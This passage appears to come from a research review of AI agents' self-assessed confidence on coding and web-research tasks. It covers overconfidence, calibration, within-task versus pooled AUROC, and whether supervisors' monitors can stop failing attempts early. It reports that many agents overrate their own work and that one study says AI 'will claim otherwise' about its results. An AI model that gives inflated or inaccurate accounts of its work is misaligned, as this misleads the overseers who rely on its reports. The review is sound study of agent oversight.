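The estimates also did little to separate successes from failures. Before the work, AUROC was 0.62 for GPT (95% interval 0.50 to 0.75), 0.64 for Claude (0.49 to 0.78) and 0.53 for Gemini. After the work, it was 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70), 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) and 0.51. Kaddour and colleagues point out that all three models ranked attempts better before seeing a patch than after, although they had less information then. The differences are small compared with the intervals, and the three models worked on the same 100 tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than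 three separate experiments would be.

Always forecasting a model's overall success rate would give a Brier score of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The models' own estimates after the work were worse, with scores of 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36 respectively.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the same overconfidence on much shorter tasks. They asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for the probability of solving each of 1,140 Python problems, then had them try. The prompt warned that a failure after a confident prediction would be "a very costly mistake". The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise solve a short problem before giving its estimate. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at ranking the problems by how likely they were to solve them. Overconfidence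 shrank steadily as general capability rose among the Claude models, but not among the GPT or Llama models.

Agents' estimates also look worse calibrated than the same models' confidence in quiz answers. Claude Opus 4.5 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.14 on ffrench-Constant and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, against 0.37 when it reviewed patches. Some of this gap probably reflects the difficulty of the software tasks rather than a problem specific to agents. The model answered 74.5% of the questions correctly but completed only 27% of the software tasks, and habitually stating fairly high confidence leads to larger calibration errors when success is rare.

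### Estimates made during the work

One would expect an agent's estimate to improve as it learns more about the task. Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates when a quarter, half and three quarters of the steps were complete:

| Model | True success rate | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | Finished patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
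| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell in all three models, but it fell about equally in successful and failed attempts. The average estimates for the two groups stayed within about 5 points of each other. Claude's confidence dropped slightly more in successful attempts (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points), the opposite of what we would expect if its estimates tracked success. Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but this may be noise because Gemini had only 22 successes.

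Between the first and last checkpoints, GPT grew more pessimistic, which moved its estimates closer to the true success rate and improved its ECE from 0.32 to 0.19. It got no better at picking out the failures, as its AUROC was 0.53 at both checkpoints. The improvement in ECE can therefore easily be mistaken for growing insight.

Claude's average estimate of success went from 17% near the end of the work to 61% for the finished patch. The attempts were the same, so their true success rate can't have changed, but the prompts differed. With the mid-task prompt, the estimator had to look for signs of confusion in an unfinished trajectory, and with the later one it had to review a complete patch. A supervisor who set a threshold using one kind of prompt would make very different decisions with the other.

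Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work to estimate its chance of success after every tool call, on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another software repair benchmark. The agent could make up to 70 calls on each task, and they told it that accurate estimates mattered more than success. All ten models they tested were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 became less so in the other study. Of the ten models, only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident.

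When an agent finished early, the researchers kept using its last estimate, so each average covers all the tasks. The rise in Sonnet's overconfidence therefore can't be due to failing attempts lasting longer.

The Sonnet models' ability to rank attempts by how likely they were to succeed first improved, then fell below its starting level. It improved because the models quickly became confident on tasks they went on to solve. But they also slowly became more confident on tasks they would fail, and by the later steps this had cancelled the gain. Most OpenAI models got better at ranking as they worked. Only four of the ten models ranked attempts significantly better after submitting than at the first step. Models trained to reason did not do better than the others, although the researchers had expected them to.

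The two studies differ in their models, their benchmarks and who gives the estimate, so it isn't clear why confidence fell in one and rose in the other. An agent that has just chosen its next step may be more likely to judge that it is making progress than an outside reader who has been prompted to look for confusion. A rise or fall in confidence means little until someone has checked it against outcomes for that model and prompt.

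### What happens when the reviewer has to look for bugs?

Kaddour and colleagues also tried an adversarial review. They told the reviewer to find problems in the finished patch, such as edge cases and gaps, before giving a probability, instead of asking it whether the patch was correct.

In one task, an agent had to make the book catalogue OpenLibrary return an additional identifier with its search results. The agent's patch, which failed, added the identifier to a list of fields to fetch. The ordinary reviewer thought this fit the surrounding code and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The adversarial reviewer traced the data further, noticed that a later function would leave the identifier out of the response, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

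Across all tasks, the adversarial review reduced expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini, and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It took 23 steps per patch instead of 13 and cost $0.52 instead of $0.23.

This improvement could come from the reviewer finding real bugs and lowering its estimates mainly for bad patches, as in the OpenLibrary case. It could also come from the prompt lowering the reviewer's estimates for all patches, which improves calibration when estimates start out too high but doesn't help anyone choose between patches.

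The Brier score can help to separate the two. If every estimate falls by the same amount d, and the estimates were too high by b on average, then the Brier score changes by

d² − 2db.

This is the improvement one would get from pure gloom. The table applies the formula to the published averages, which are rounded:

| Model | Fall on successful patches | Fall on failed patches | Brier score, ordinary review | Brier score after a uniform fall | Brier score, adversarial review |
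|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

A uniform fall in the estimates would account for nearly all of the improvement in every model. GPT's estimates fell equally on good and bad patches and its AUROC did not rise (0.58 before, 0.55 after), so there is no sign of any other effect. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further on failed patches, and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini and from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude. This suggests that their reviewers found some real bugs, but with 100 tasks neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

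Where the adversarial prompt only shifts the estimates, rescaling them with a formula calibrates them better. Platt scaling converts a stated confidence s into 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(αs + β)</sup>), where α and β are numbers fitted to past outcomes. Applied to GPT's ordinary reviews, it reduced ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the adversarial prompt. Because the reviews had an AUROC of only 0.58, most of the rescaled estimates were probably close to the overall success rate of 35%. Unlike Platt scaling, the adversarial prompt doesn't need past outcomes, which someone starting on a new kind of task may not have.

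Models often agree on a wrong prediction, so asking several of them does not easily produce a reliable one. Before the work began, all three models made the same pass-or-fail prediction on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Under adversarial review, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right in 38% of those cases.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) offers better evidence that a strong model can recognize good work. The small model Qwen3.5-9B made 32 attempts at each of 100 command-line tasks, and several models scored every attempt from its commands and outputs. They were instructed to be strict and to disregard the agent's own claims of success. Picking one attempt per task at random gives a success rate of 42%, while a perfect reviewer would reach only 85% because some tasks had no successful attempt. Picking the attempts scored highest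 by GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, gives 65%, which closes about half of the gap between random and perfect selection. Qwen3.5-9B's own scores give 54%.

Like within-task AUROC, this test compares only attempts at the same task. The logs also contain error messages and test output, which make success easier to judge than it is from a patch. Small models often failed to use this evidence. Qwen3.5-9B completed one task in only 1 of 32 attempts, but it scored 31 of those attempts as successes.

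### Deciding whether to attempt a task

Overconfidence matters most when an agent can decline a task and failure has serious consequences. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering a model nine Python problems, one at a time. For each problem, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it earned a dollar for a working solution and lost a dollar for a failed one. Earlier offers, solutions and results stayed in its context, so it could learn from them.

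The researchers chose the problems so that half were ones the model could solve. If it accepts a fraction a of those and a fraction b of the rest, its expected profit per offer is

½(a − b) dollars.

A model earns nothing if it accepts every problem or declines every problem. It earns 50 cents if it judges its own ability perfectly, and 20 cents if it accepts 70% of the problems it can solve and 30% of those it can't.

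Experience helped some models and not others. Claude Sonnet 3.5 began by accepting most offers, but by the fifth it was accepting about half, which is the right proportion, so its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every offer and earned about zero throughout. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved greatly, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All of the models remained overconfident. After failing at about half of the problems, they still predicted success on more than half of the new ones, although the instructions stated that accepting an offer and then failing was a sign of overconfidence.

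The models that improved had hardly become better at telling solvable problems from unsolvable ones. They could already rank problems by solvability somewhat better than chance, but they made no use of this ranking when they accepted almost every problem. Being more selective was enough for them to earn money from it.

It is less clear how much self-knowledge this required. The researchers built the offers from 271 problems that all the models in the original test had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. A model could therefore choose perfectly by judging only how hard each problem was in general. Kadavath and colleagues raised the same doubt about their predictors.

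Barkan and colleagues also concluded that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their stated probabilities. At any given level of accumulated profit, each model accepted offers when its stated confidence was above some threshold and declined them when it was below, with few exceptions. On this account, the models lost money because their probability estimates were too high.

The thresholds also indicate how averse a model is to losses. A model with profit w and threshold p should be indifferent between accepting and declining when its confidence is exactly p. If u is the value that it places on each level of profit, then

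p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w),

and therefore

[u(w) − u(w − 1)] / [u(w + 1) − u(w)] = p / (1 − p).

A model that accepts offers only when its stated confidence is above 80% acts as if a lost dollar counted four times as much as a gained one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense, so a small drop in stated confidence could make them accept far fewer offers.

The evidence for rationality is weaker than it may sound. Barkan and colleagues treat the fact that u always increases with profit as a sign of rationality, but the equation guarantees this for any threshold between 0 and 100%. The remaining evidence is the consistency of the thresholds. The models gave the probability and then the decision in a single line, so some consistency between them is unsurprising.

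Overconfidence could also explain the high thresholds. If a model succeeds only about 50% of the time when it states 80%, then refusing a one-dollar bet whenever its stated chance is below 80% is sound judgment. Its decisions would then reflect the real odds better than its stated numbers do. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from risk aversion.

### Evidence from newer models

The models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, and agents have become much more capable since. Later results are more varied, and most measure something slightly different.

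Suvarna and colleagues asked for a probability before each command-line task, then measured the true chance from up to 32 attempts, which is much more precise than a single pass or fail. They used two benchmarks, the second of them harder:

| Model | Success rate, easier benchmark | Overconfidence | Success rate, harder benchmark | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
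| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

The large model was the least overconfident, although an agent that succeeds 73% of the time can't overestimate its success rate by more than 27 points. On the easier benchmark, the large model's Brier score was 0.21, about the same as the 0.20 it would have had from predicting a 73% chance of success every time. The two small models scored clearly worse than they would have by always predicting their own average success rates.

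In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked coding agents to rebuild programs, each from its documentation and a working copy whose source code was hidden. The agents rated their finished work from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with scores on hidden tests. The ratings are estimates of quality, not probabilities of success. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20 points on average, and their ratings were almost unrelated to how well they had done on a particular task. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, sometimes giving a rating in the mid-90s to work that scored below 50.

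Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. It gave itself 86 on each of two programs that scored 99.5 and 96.7. This apparent departure from the earlier pattern may owe more to better programming than to better self-assessment. Opus 5 scored 96.8% on these tasks, against 82% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and an agent that habitually gives itself about 85 will underrate excellent work and overrate poor work. On the hardest example, a rebuild of the programming language PHP, both models guessed around 70, but their scores were 7 and 14.5.

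Some current models also seem to underestimate their general ability. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, asked models to estimate their own score on an index that combines many capability benchmarks. Recent models generally guessed too low, and Claude Fable 5.2 gave itself a score similar to the one the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave itself. Letting models test themselves with code and web access hardly changed their estimates. These were quick experiments, but they suggest that a model can underestimate its general ability and still overestimate its chances on a specific task.

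Tests of the newest models on realistic work mostly measure the quality of the work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had models do tasks that the research group Epoch AI does regularly. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% under the group's marking scheme. In a November update, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Models that fall short like this could easily be overconfident, but the scores don't show whether they predicted their shortcomings.

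In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper. The best attempt achieved 15% of that paper's improvement. Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise".

The detailed evidence on success probabilities in long coding tasks covers models up to GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. For 2026 models, there are advance estimates from GLM-5.2 and self-ratings from Claude Opus 4.8 and 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. None of these studies measured success probabilities from Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Opus 5 differed so much from its predecessor that the 2025 figures may no longer apply.

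### Why are the estimates too high?

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch anchors the reviewer's estimate. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the agent started, the estimator gave it a 45% chance of success, because the agent would need the exact name of a setting and had nowhere to look it up. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed.

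Anchoring may well explain cases like this one, but it can't be the main cause of overconfidence, because the estimates were already far too high before there was a patch to see. On average, seeing the patch raised GPT's estimate by only about 3 points and lowered Claude's and Gemini's.

A preference for one's own work doesn't fit the data much better. On 25 tasks, both GPT and Gemini rated GPT's patches about 20 percentage points higher than Gemini's. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. This would fit GPT's patches being better or better presented, and GPT did succeed more often overall. Both reviewers were overconfident about both sets of patches.

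Reluctance to state low numbers fits Gemini 3 Pro well, since its estimates of success averaged 99% before it started, leaving almost no room to mark a task as difficult. It is less convincing as a general explanation, because other models did give low estimates. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates averaged 17% late in its attempts, below its true success rate. Even Qwen3.5-9B, the most overconfident model in its study, estimated an 18% chance of success on one task where its true rate was 3%.

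The agents that Barkan and colleagues tested were overconfident even though they could run code throughout. So being unable to run code may not explain why the reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study were overconfident, though it must have made it harder for them to discover what was wrong.

Models seem to judge how manageable a task looks and take little account of their own ability, which would explain most of these results. For example, on one of Suvarna and colleagues' tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both gave themselves an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

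Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both predicted running times of roughly an hour and a half for most programs. This was about right for Claude, which averaged 85 minutes, but about four times too long for GPT, which averaged 17.5. In a related experiment with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, letting the agent read the documentation or explore the environment first did not consistently make its forecast more accurate.

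If this explanation is right, the models lack a record of their own results on similar tasks. The offers experiment supplied a short one, which helped some models choose better, though none fully corrected its estimates. Training on many outcomes can help more. The small agent in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* learned to predict from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was worse at predicting which of several attempts at the same task would succeed.

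## How early does stated confidence reveal that a long task will fail?

An agent researching a question may run dozens of web searches before it answers, and a supervisor would like to know early which attempts to abandon. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had agents state their confidence at every step of such tasks. Confidence at the last step distinguished right answers from wrong ones well, but halfway through it was only slightly better than guessing.

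Five open-weight models made eight attempts at each of 646 questions from BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, and Humanity's Last Exam. Answering the BrowseComp and BrowseComp-zh questions requires persistent searching for obscure facts. The models could search Google and read web pages, with a limit of 80 tool calls per attempt. The average attempt took 32 steps on BrowseComp, 21 on BrowseComp-zh and 14 on Humanity's Last Exam.

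To compare attempts of different lengths, Li and colleagues measured progress as a percentage of the finished attempt, leaving out attempts with fewer than 11 steps. The table gives the AUROC of verbal confidence at four points, averaged over the three benchmarks:

| Model | Success rate | 20% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41% | 0.533 | 0.583 | 0.532 | 0.855 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 39% | 0.561 | 0.585 | 0.593 | 0.851 |
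| GLM-4.7 | 38% | 0.576 | 0.594 | 0.625 | 0.852 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50% | 0.564 | 0.561 | 0.567 | 0.876 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62% | 0.645 | 0.671 | 0.647 | 0.820 |

The mean at completion was 0.85. Li and colleagues also tested four scores computed from token probabilities. None of the signals had a mean AUROC above 0.60 halfway through the task or reached 0.70 at 90% of the way through. Using the lowest confidence stated so far, instead of the latest, raised the mean AUROC at halfway from 0.60 to 0.62. Classifiers that combined five signals did no better than verbal confidence alone.

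The agents were also badly calibrated. Halfway through, their stated confidence averaged 77%, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded, and the ECE was 0.46. At completion, average confidence had fallen to 65% and ECE to 0.34. Both times, the ECE equals the gap between average confidence and the success rate, which can happen only if confidence is too high in practically every bin. The agents were therefore overconfident whether they stated high or low confidence.

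Part of the halfway gap may come from the wording of the question. In the main experiments, agents estimated how likely the current step was to retrieve useful information, so an agent could correctly answer 90% on a task that it would go on to fail. Li and colleagues therefore asked one model, on the two BrowseComp benchmarks, for the probability that continuing along the current path would lead to the correct answer. They tested two methods, having the agent state this probability before each tool call or asking for it in a separate call to the model after each step. AUROC was again weak early on and rose sharply towards the end.

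This makes it less likely that the wording explains the weak early signal, but doesn't rule it out, because none of the three prompts asked simply whether the agent would eventually succeed. An agent may have little confidence in its current path and still have good reason to expect to find a better one.

### Path switching

Li and colleagues think confidence becomes informative so late because of path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In their example, the agent has to identify Francis L. Bartels from three clues: he was headmaster of a school between the 1940s and 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate, and became an ambassador in the 1970s.

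| Step | What the agent does | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for a headmaster who became an ambassador | 70% |
| 2 | Rewords the same search | 65% |
| 3 | Switches to headmasters whose students won a Nobel Prize | 60% |
| 4 | Switches again, combining headmaster, laureate and ambassador | 55% |
| 5 | Opens the Wikipedia page on Bartels | 85% |
| 6 | Searches for Nobel laureates from Bartels's school | 90% |
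| 7 | Confirms the answer | 95% |

Confidence fell over the first four steps while the agent worked towards the right query. A supervisor who interrupted whenever confidence dropped below 60% would have stepped in at step 4, just before the agent found the right page.

To count switches, the researchers searched the trajectories for 24 text patterns, such as "let me try a different approach". They checked this method against 200 trajectories they had labelled by hand. Nearly every switch it detected was real, but it missed about a quarter of the real switches, so the true counts are probably higher. It found at least one switch in 87% of attempts on BrowseComp, 70% on BrowseComp-zh and 37% on Humanity's Last Exam. On BrowseComp, it found an average of 8.5 switches per attempt.

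In the five steps before the last detected switch, the rank correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 for every model and benchmark. Five steps after the switch, it had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5. In successful attempts, final confidence was 15 points above its average over the first 70% of the attempt, while in failed attempts it was 6 points below that average.

This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The steps after the last switch are also the closest to the end, when the agent has gathered the most evidence, so confidence might have improved there without any switching. A fairer test would compare them with steps equally close to the end in attempts without a late switch. The pattern is also of limited use to a supervisor, who can't know during an attempt whether a switch will be the last.

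Coding tasks offer some further support. On TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the halfway AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested. Only half of the attempts contained a switch, with an average of 2.1 per attempt. Li and colleagues suggest that commands that change files commit an agent to its path, whereas web searches do not. But the two kinds of task differ in many other ways. Also, the mid-task estimates that Kaddour and colleagues collected on software repairs were close to chance.

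### Should a supervisor interrupt or wait?

Suppose a supervisor flags every attempt in which the agent's stated confidence is below 80% at the halfway point. On average, 68% of the flagged attempts fail, compared with 62% of all attempts. Out of 100 attempts, the rule would flag about 38 of the 62 failures and 18 of the 38 successes. Flagging finished attempts with confidence below 90% works much better, and would catch about 47 of the failures and flag only 6 of the successes.

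Li and colleagues then compared two existing methods that act on confidence. AUQ makes the agent pause to reflect and replan whenever its confidence falls below 80%. BrowseConf-Neg lets the agent finish and, if its final confidence is below 90%, restarts the task with a warning that the previous answer was probably wrong, up to ten attempts in total. For a similar number of steps, restarting after completion was more accurate than interrupting for both models tested and on all three benchmarks.

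The two methods differ in more than timing, because only BrowseConf-Neg restarts the agent from scratch and rules out an earlier answer. A comparison with restarts chosen at random would show how much of the benefit comes from the confidence scores.

An outside observer may be able to detect trouble earlier than the agent does. Li and colleagues had the model GLM-5.1 read GLM-4.7's BrowseComp trajectories for signs such as repeated failed searches. At the halfway point, GLM-5.1's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. But repeated failed searches may only indicate that the question is hard, not that this attempt is going worse than another attempt at the same question would.

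### Hard tasks and bad runs

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this problem with two software repairs from Django, a framework for building websites. The same agent attempted each repair ten times, succeeding nine times on one and once on the other. A predictor could assign each attempt the overall failure rate for its task, 10% for the easy repair and 90% for the hard one, without using any information from the attempt itself.

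Pooled over both repairs, the ten successes and ten failures make 100 pairs:

| Success from | Failure from | Pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy repair | Hard repair | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Hard repair | Easy repair | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Same repair | Same repair | 9 + 9 = 18 | 9 (ties count one half) |

The predictor ranks 90 of the 100 pairs correctly, so its pooled AUROC is 0.90. Its within-task AUROC is 0.50, because it gives all attempts at the same repair the same score. It would help someone choose a repair, but it wouldn't help them decide which attempts at that repair to stop.

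In general,

A<sub>pooled</sub> = w · A<sub>within</sub> + (1 − w) · A<sub>cross</sub>,

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task, and A<sub>cross</sub> is the AUROC over the remaining pairs. In the Django example, w is 0.18. Benchmarks with hundreds or thousands of tasks have a far smaller w, below 0.0007 in the main datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed. Pooled AUROC is then almost entirely a comparison between attempts at different tasks.

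The researchers applied this to four collections of recorded attempts, most of them at coding tasks. The largest contains about 80,000 attempts at software repairs by three Llama models. Classifiers predicted failure from features of the attempt so far, such as the number of error messages and repeated actions. None of the classifiers used the agent's stated confidence.

| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
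|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on the same task | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 2 turns of the attempt | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Attempts that end early are missing from the later rows, which could distort the trend. But among attempts that lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC still rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten, so signs of failure build up slowly within an attempt.

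With a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 for the first twenty turns. Across 17 models in another collection, failures were harder to predict in more capable models (rank correlation −0.66). Within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.50 for the two strongest. One possible reason is that strong agents avoid obvious blunders, so their remaining failures are hard to recognise. Overall, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues put the early within-task AUROC of the monitors they tested at 0.50 to 0.55.

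In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) found much the same in 147,002 coding attempts. They trained a small language model to tell successful from failed attempts at the same task, but after 20,000 tokens its within-task AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. By that point, 88% of the attempts in their main collection had run tests. A simpler predictor reached 0.54 after 40,000 tokens and 0.56 after 60,000, when only 23% of the attempts were still running. The two studies share an author and one large dataset, so they are not fully independent.

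### Do the model's activations give an earlier warning?

The text of an attempt might lack information that the model nevertheless computes. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues checked this with two open models, each of which had made ten attempts at the same 500 software repairs. They replayed the attempts, recorded the activations after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns, and trained probes to predict failure. (A later section explains how probes work.)

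The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The probes worked, since they recovered a planted signal perfectly. They could also identify which software project a task came from and how long the attempt was. The Laguna data were enough to rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or more, but not a weaker signal.

Pooled results can mislead here. Three measures of the attempt's length so far gave a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe at all four checkpoints, but their within-task AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

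Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found the same effect in mathematical reasoning. A probe that read a model's activations after only four tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to a published result Bulut was reconstructing. When the comparison was limited to attempts at the same problem, the AUROC fell to 0.496, which is about chance. Bulut did find a slight within-problem signal with a probe trained specifically for it. These results concern linear probes and fairly small models.

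### How accurate must a monitor be before stopping early pays?

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated this by replaying recorded attempts, with the aim of solving as many tasks as possible within a fixed token budget. Their baseline chose which task to try next by its estimated chance of success per token, starting from another model's record on the same tasks, and didn't monitor attempts.

Choosing tasks well roughly tripled the number that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved with a budget of 2 million tokens, from 53 when it went through the tasks in turn to 162. In the experiments with Laguna, adding a real monitor that could stop attempts after five turns slightly lowered the number of tasks solved at every budget, though the differences were within the noise.

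The researchers then simulated monitors with different levels of accuracy. Stopping attempts after five turns helped only when within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. If the monitor made most of its errors on hard tasks, it needed 0.90 or more. On the attempts by Qwen3-Coder-480B, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens. When the budget is tight, there are plenty of promising tasks to try, and a method that already chooses those wastes few tokens on failures, so stopping early saves little. The exact thresholds would differ for other agents and budgets, but these are far above the 0.50 to 0.55 that early monitors achieve.

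Restarting is another option, but a new attempt has to repeat work that the old one had done. Srinivasan and colleagues simulated a rule that stopped the less promising half of attempts at 20,000 tokens and began again, with a total of 75,000 tokens per task. Letting the attempts continue solved 5 to 8 percentage points more tasks than this rule in all four settings. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) reports better results for restarts that keep the abandoned attempt's edits. These solved 3 to 4 percentage points more tasks for three open-weight models, but used 21% to 37% more tokens. In a comparison from that paper, which Srinivasan and colleagues cite, keeping the edits raised the success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting from scratch raised it only to 66.8%, so most of the benefit came from the saved work.

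Early stopping can more easily reduce costs when there is only one attempt at each task. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, trained a small model to predict failure from an agent's three most recent steps. Its AUROC was 0.64 after five steps of attempts by GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Verified. The monitor stopped only 5% of the failures and 1% of the successes, and reduced the cost per solved task by 4.5%. On SWE-bench Pro, it reduced the cost by 24% but stopped 28% of the attempts that would have succeeded. The AUROC compares attempts at different tasks, so the monitor may mostly recognise hard tasks. That can still save money, because giving up on a hard task is often the cheapest choice.

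### How much of the 0.85 is task difficulty?

Li and colleagues compute AUROC over attempts pooled from all questions. With 200 BrowseComp questions and the same number of attempts at each, at most 1 in 200 pairs of a successful and a failed attempt can come from the same question. If final confidence went from ranking attempts at the same question no better than chance to ranking them perfectly, and nothing else changed, the pooled AUROC would rise by no more than 0.0025. The reported 0.85 is therefore almost no evidence about within-task AUROC.

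Task difficulty alone could produce an AUROC as high as the 0.915 of GLM-4.7's final confidence on BrowseComp. Li and colleagues divided the questions into three groups by how often GLM-4.7 answered them correctly. Its success rates were 5% on the hard questions, 50% on the medium ones and 91% on the easy ones. If 60% of the questions were hard, 15% medium and 25% easy, its overall success rate would be 33%, and a score that only identified a question's group would have an AUROC of 0.92. This estimate is slightly too high, because the same attempts were used to form the groups and to measure their success rates.

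The study's agreement scores support the same conclusion. Discrete semantic entropy measures how much the answers from all eight attempts at a question differ in meaning. It gives one number for the whole question, so it can't distinguish good attempts at that question from bad ones. Yet its AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.84 for the two models tested. This was higher than the AUROC of verbal confidence on Humanity's Last Exam and 0.03 to 0.07 lower on the other two benchmarks.

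Difficulty probably doesn't explain everything, however. In the medium group, GLM-4.7 answered each question correctly in three, four or five of its eight attempts. Across all these attempts, a score that depended only on the question could have an AUROC of at most 0.625, which it would reach if half the questions had three successes and half had five. Five steps after the last path switch, GLM-4.7's confidence had an AUROC of 0.82. That figure covers only attempts with a switch, so the 0.625 limit applies only approximately, but the difference is large. Late confidence therefore seems to contain information about how an attempt went.

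If question difficulty alone can produce an AUROC of around 0.9, an AUROC of only 0.60 at the halfway point means the agents' confidence at that stage hardly reflected even how hard the question was.

Direct measurements of within-task AUROC for stated confidence are scarce. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* reports some for small Qwen2.5 models in ALFWorld, before any training in calibration:

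| AUROC of stated confidence | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, all steps | 0.740 | 0.698 |
| Within-task, all steps | 0.651 | 0.653 |
| Within-task, same step number | 0.633 | 0.616 |
| Pooled, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.722 |
| Within-task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.456 |

The 7-billion-parameter model's early confidence loses between a third and a half of its advantage over guessing when runs are compared only with other runs of the same task. The larger model's early confidence did not detectably help distinguish failed runs from successful runs of the same task. Each same-task figure for the first three steps is based on only about 20 tasks.

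Evidence from single answers also suggests caution about relying on stated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) gave models a correct and a wrong answer to the same trivia question and compared their stated confidence in each. Confidence was higher for the correct answer in 32% of pairs, equal in 46% and lower in 22%. Counting ties as one half, the models ranked 55% of the pairs correctly. An agent that has just spent 30 steps checking sources has much more information, so its final confidence may well distinguish correct answers from wrong ones better.

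Li and colleagues' existing attempts could largely settle the question. Each medium question supplies 15 or 16 pairs of a successful and a failed attempt, so comparing final confidence within those pairs would give the missing figure. The early comparisons should also use fixed step numbers, because nobody knows during an attempt when it is half over. In one of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' tests, measuring progress as a share of the finished attempt raised a monitor's pooled AUROC from 0.57 to 0.63, largely by leaking the attempt's final length. Testing a prompt that asks about eventual success and allows for changes of path would require new attempts.

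A supervisor can run several attempts at a question and keep the most confident one if final confidence has a within-task AUROC near 0.8. If that AUROC is near 0.5, final confidence can only help the supervisor decide which questions to pass to a human.

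## Can agents say how sure they are about what they cannot observe?

A task's chance of success depends on everything the agent has yet to do. But whether a storage volume holds live data is already settled, so an agent's confidence about it should depend only on the evidence it has seen. In some artificial tasks, researchers can calculate exactly how confident the agent should be about such a fact.

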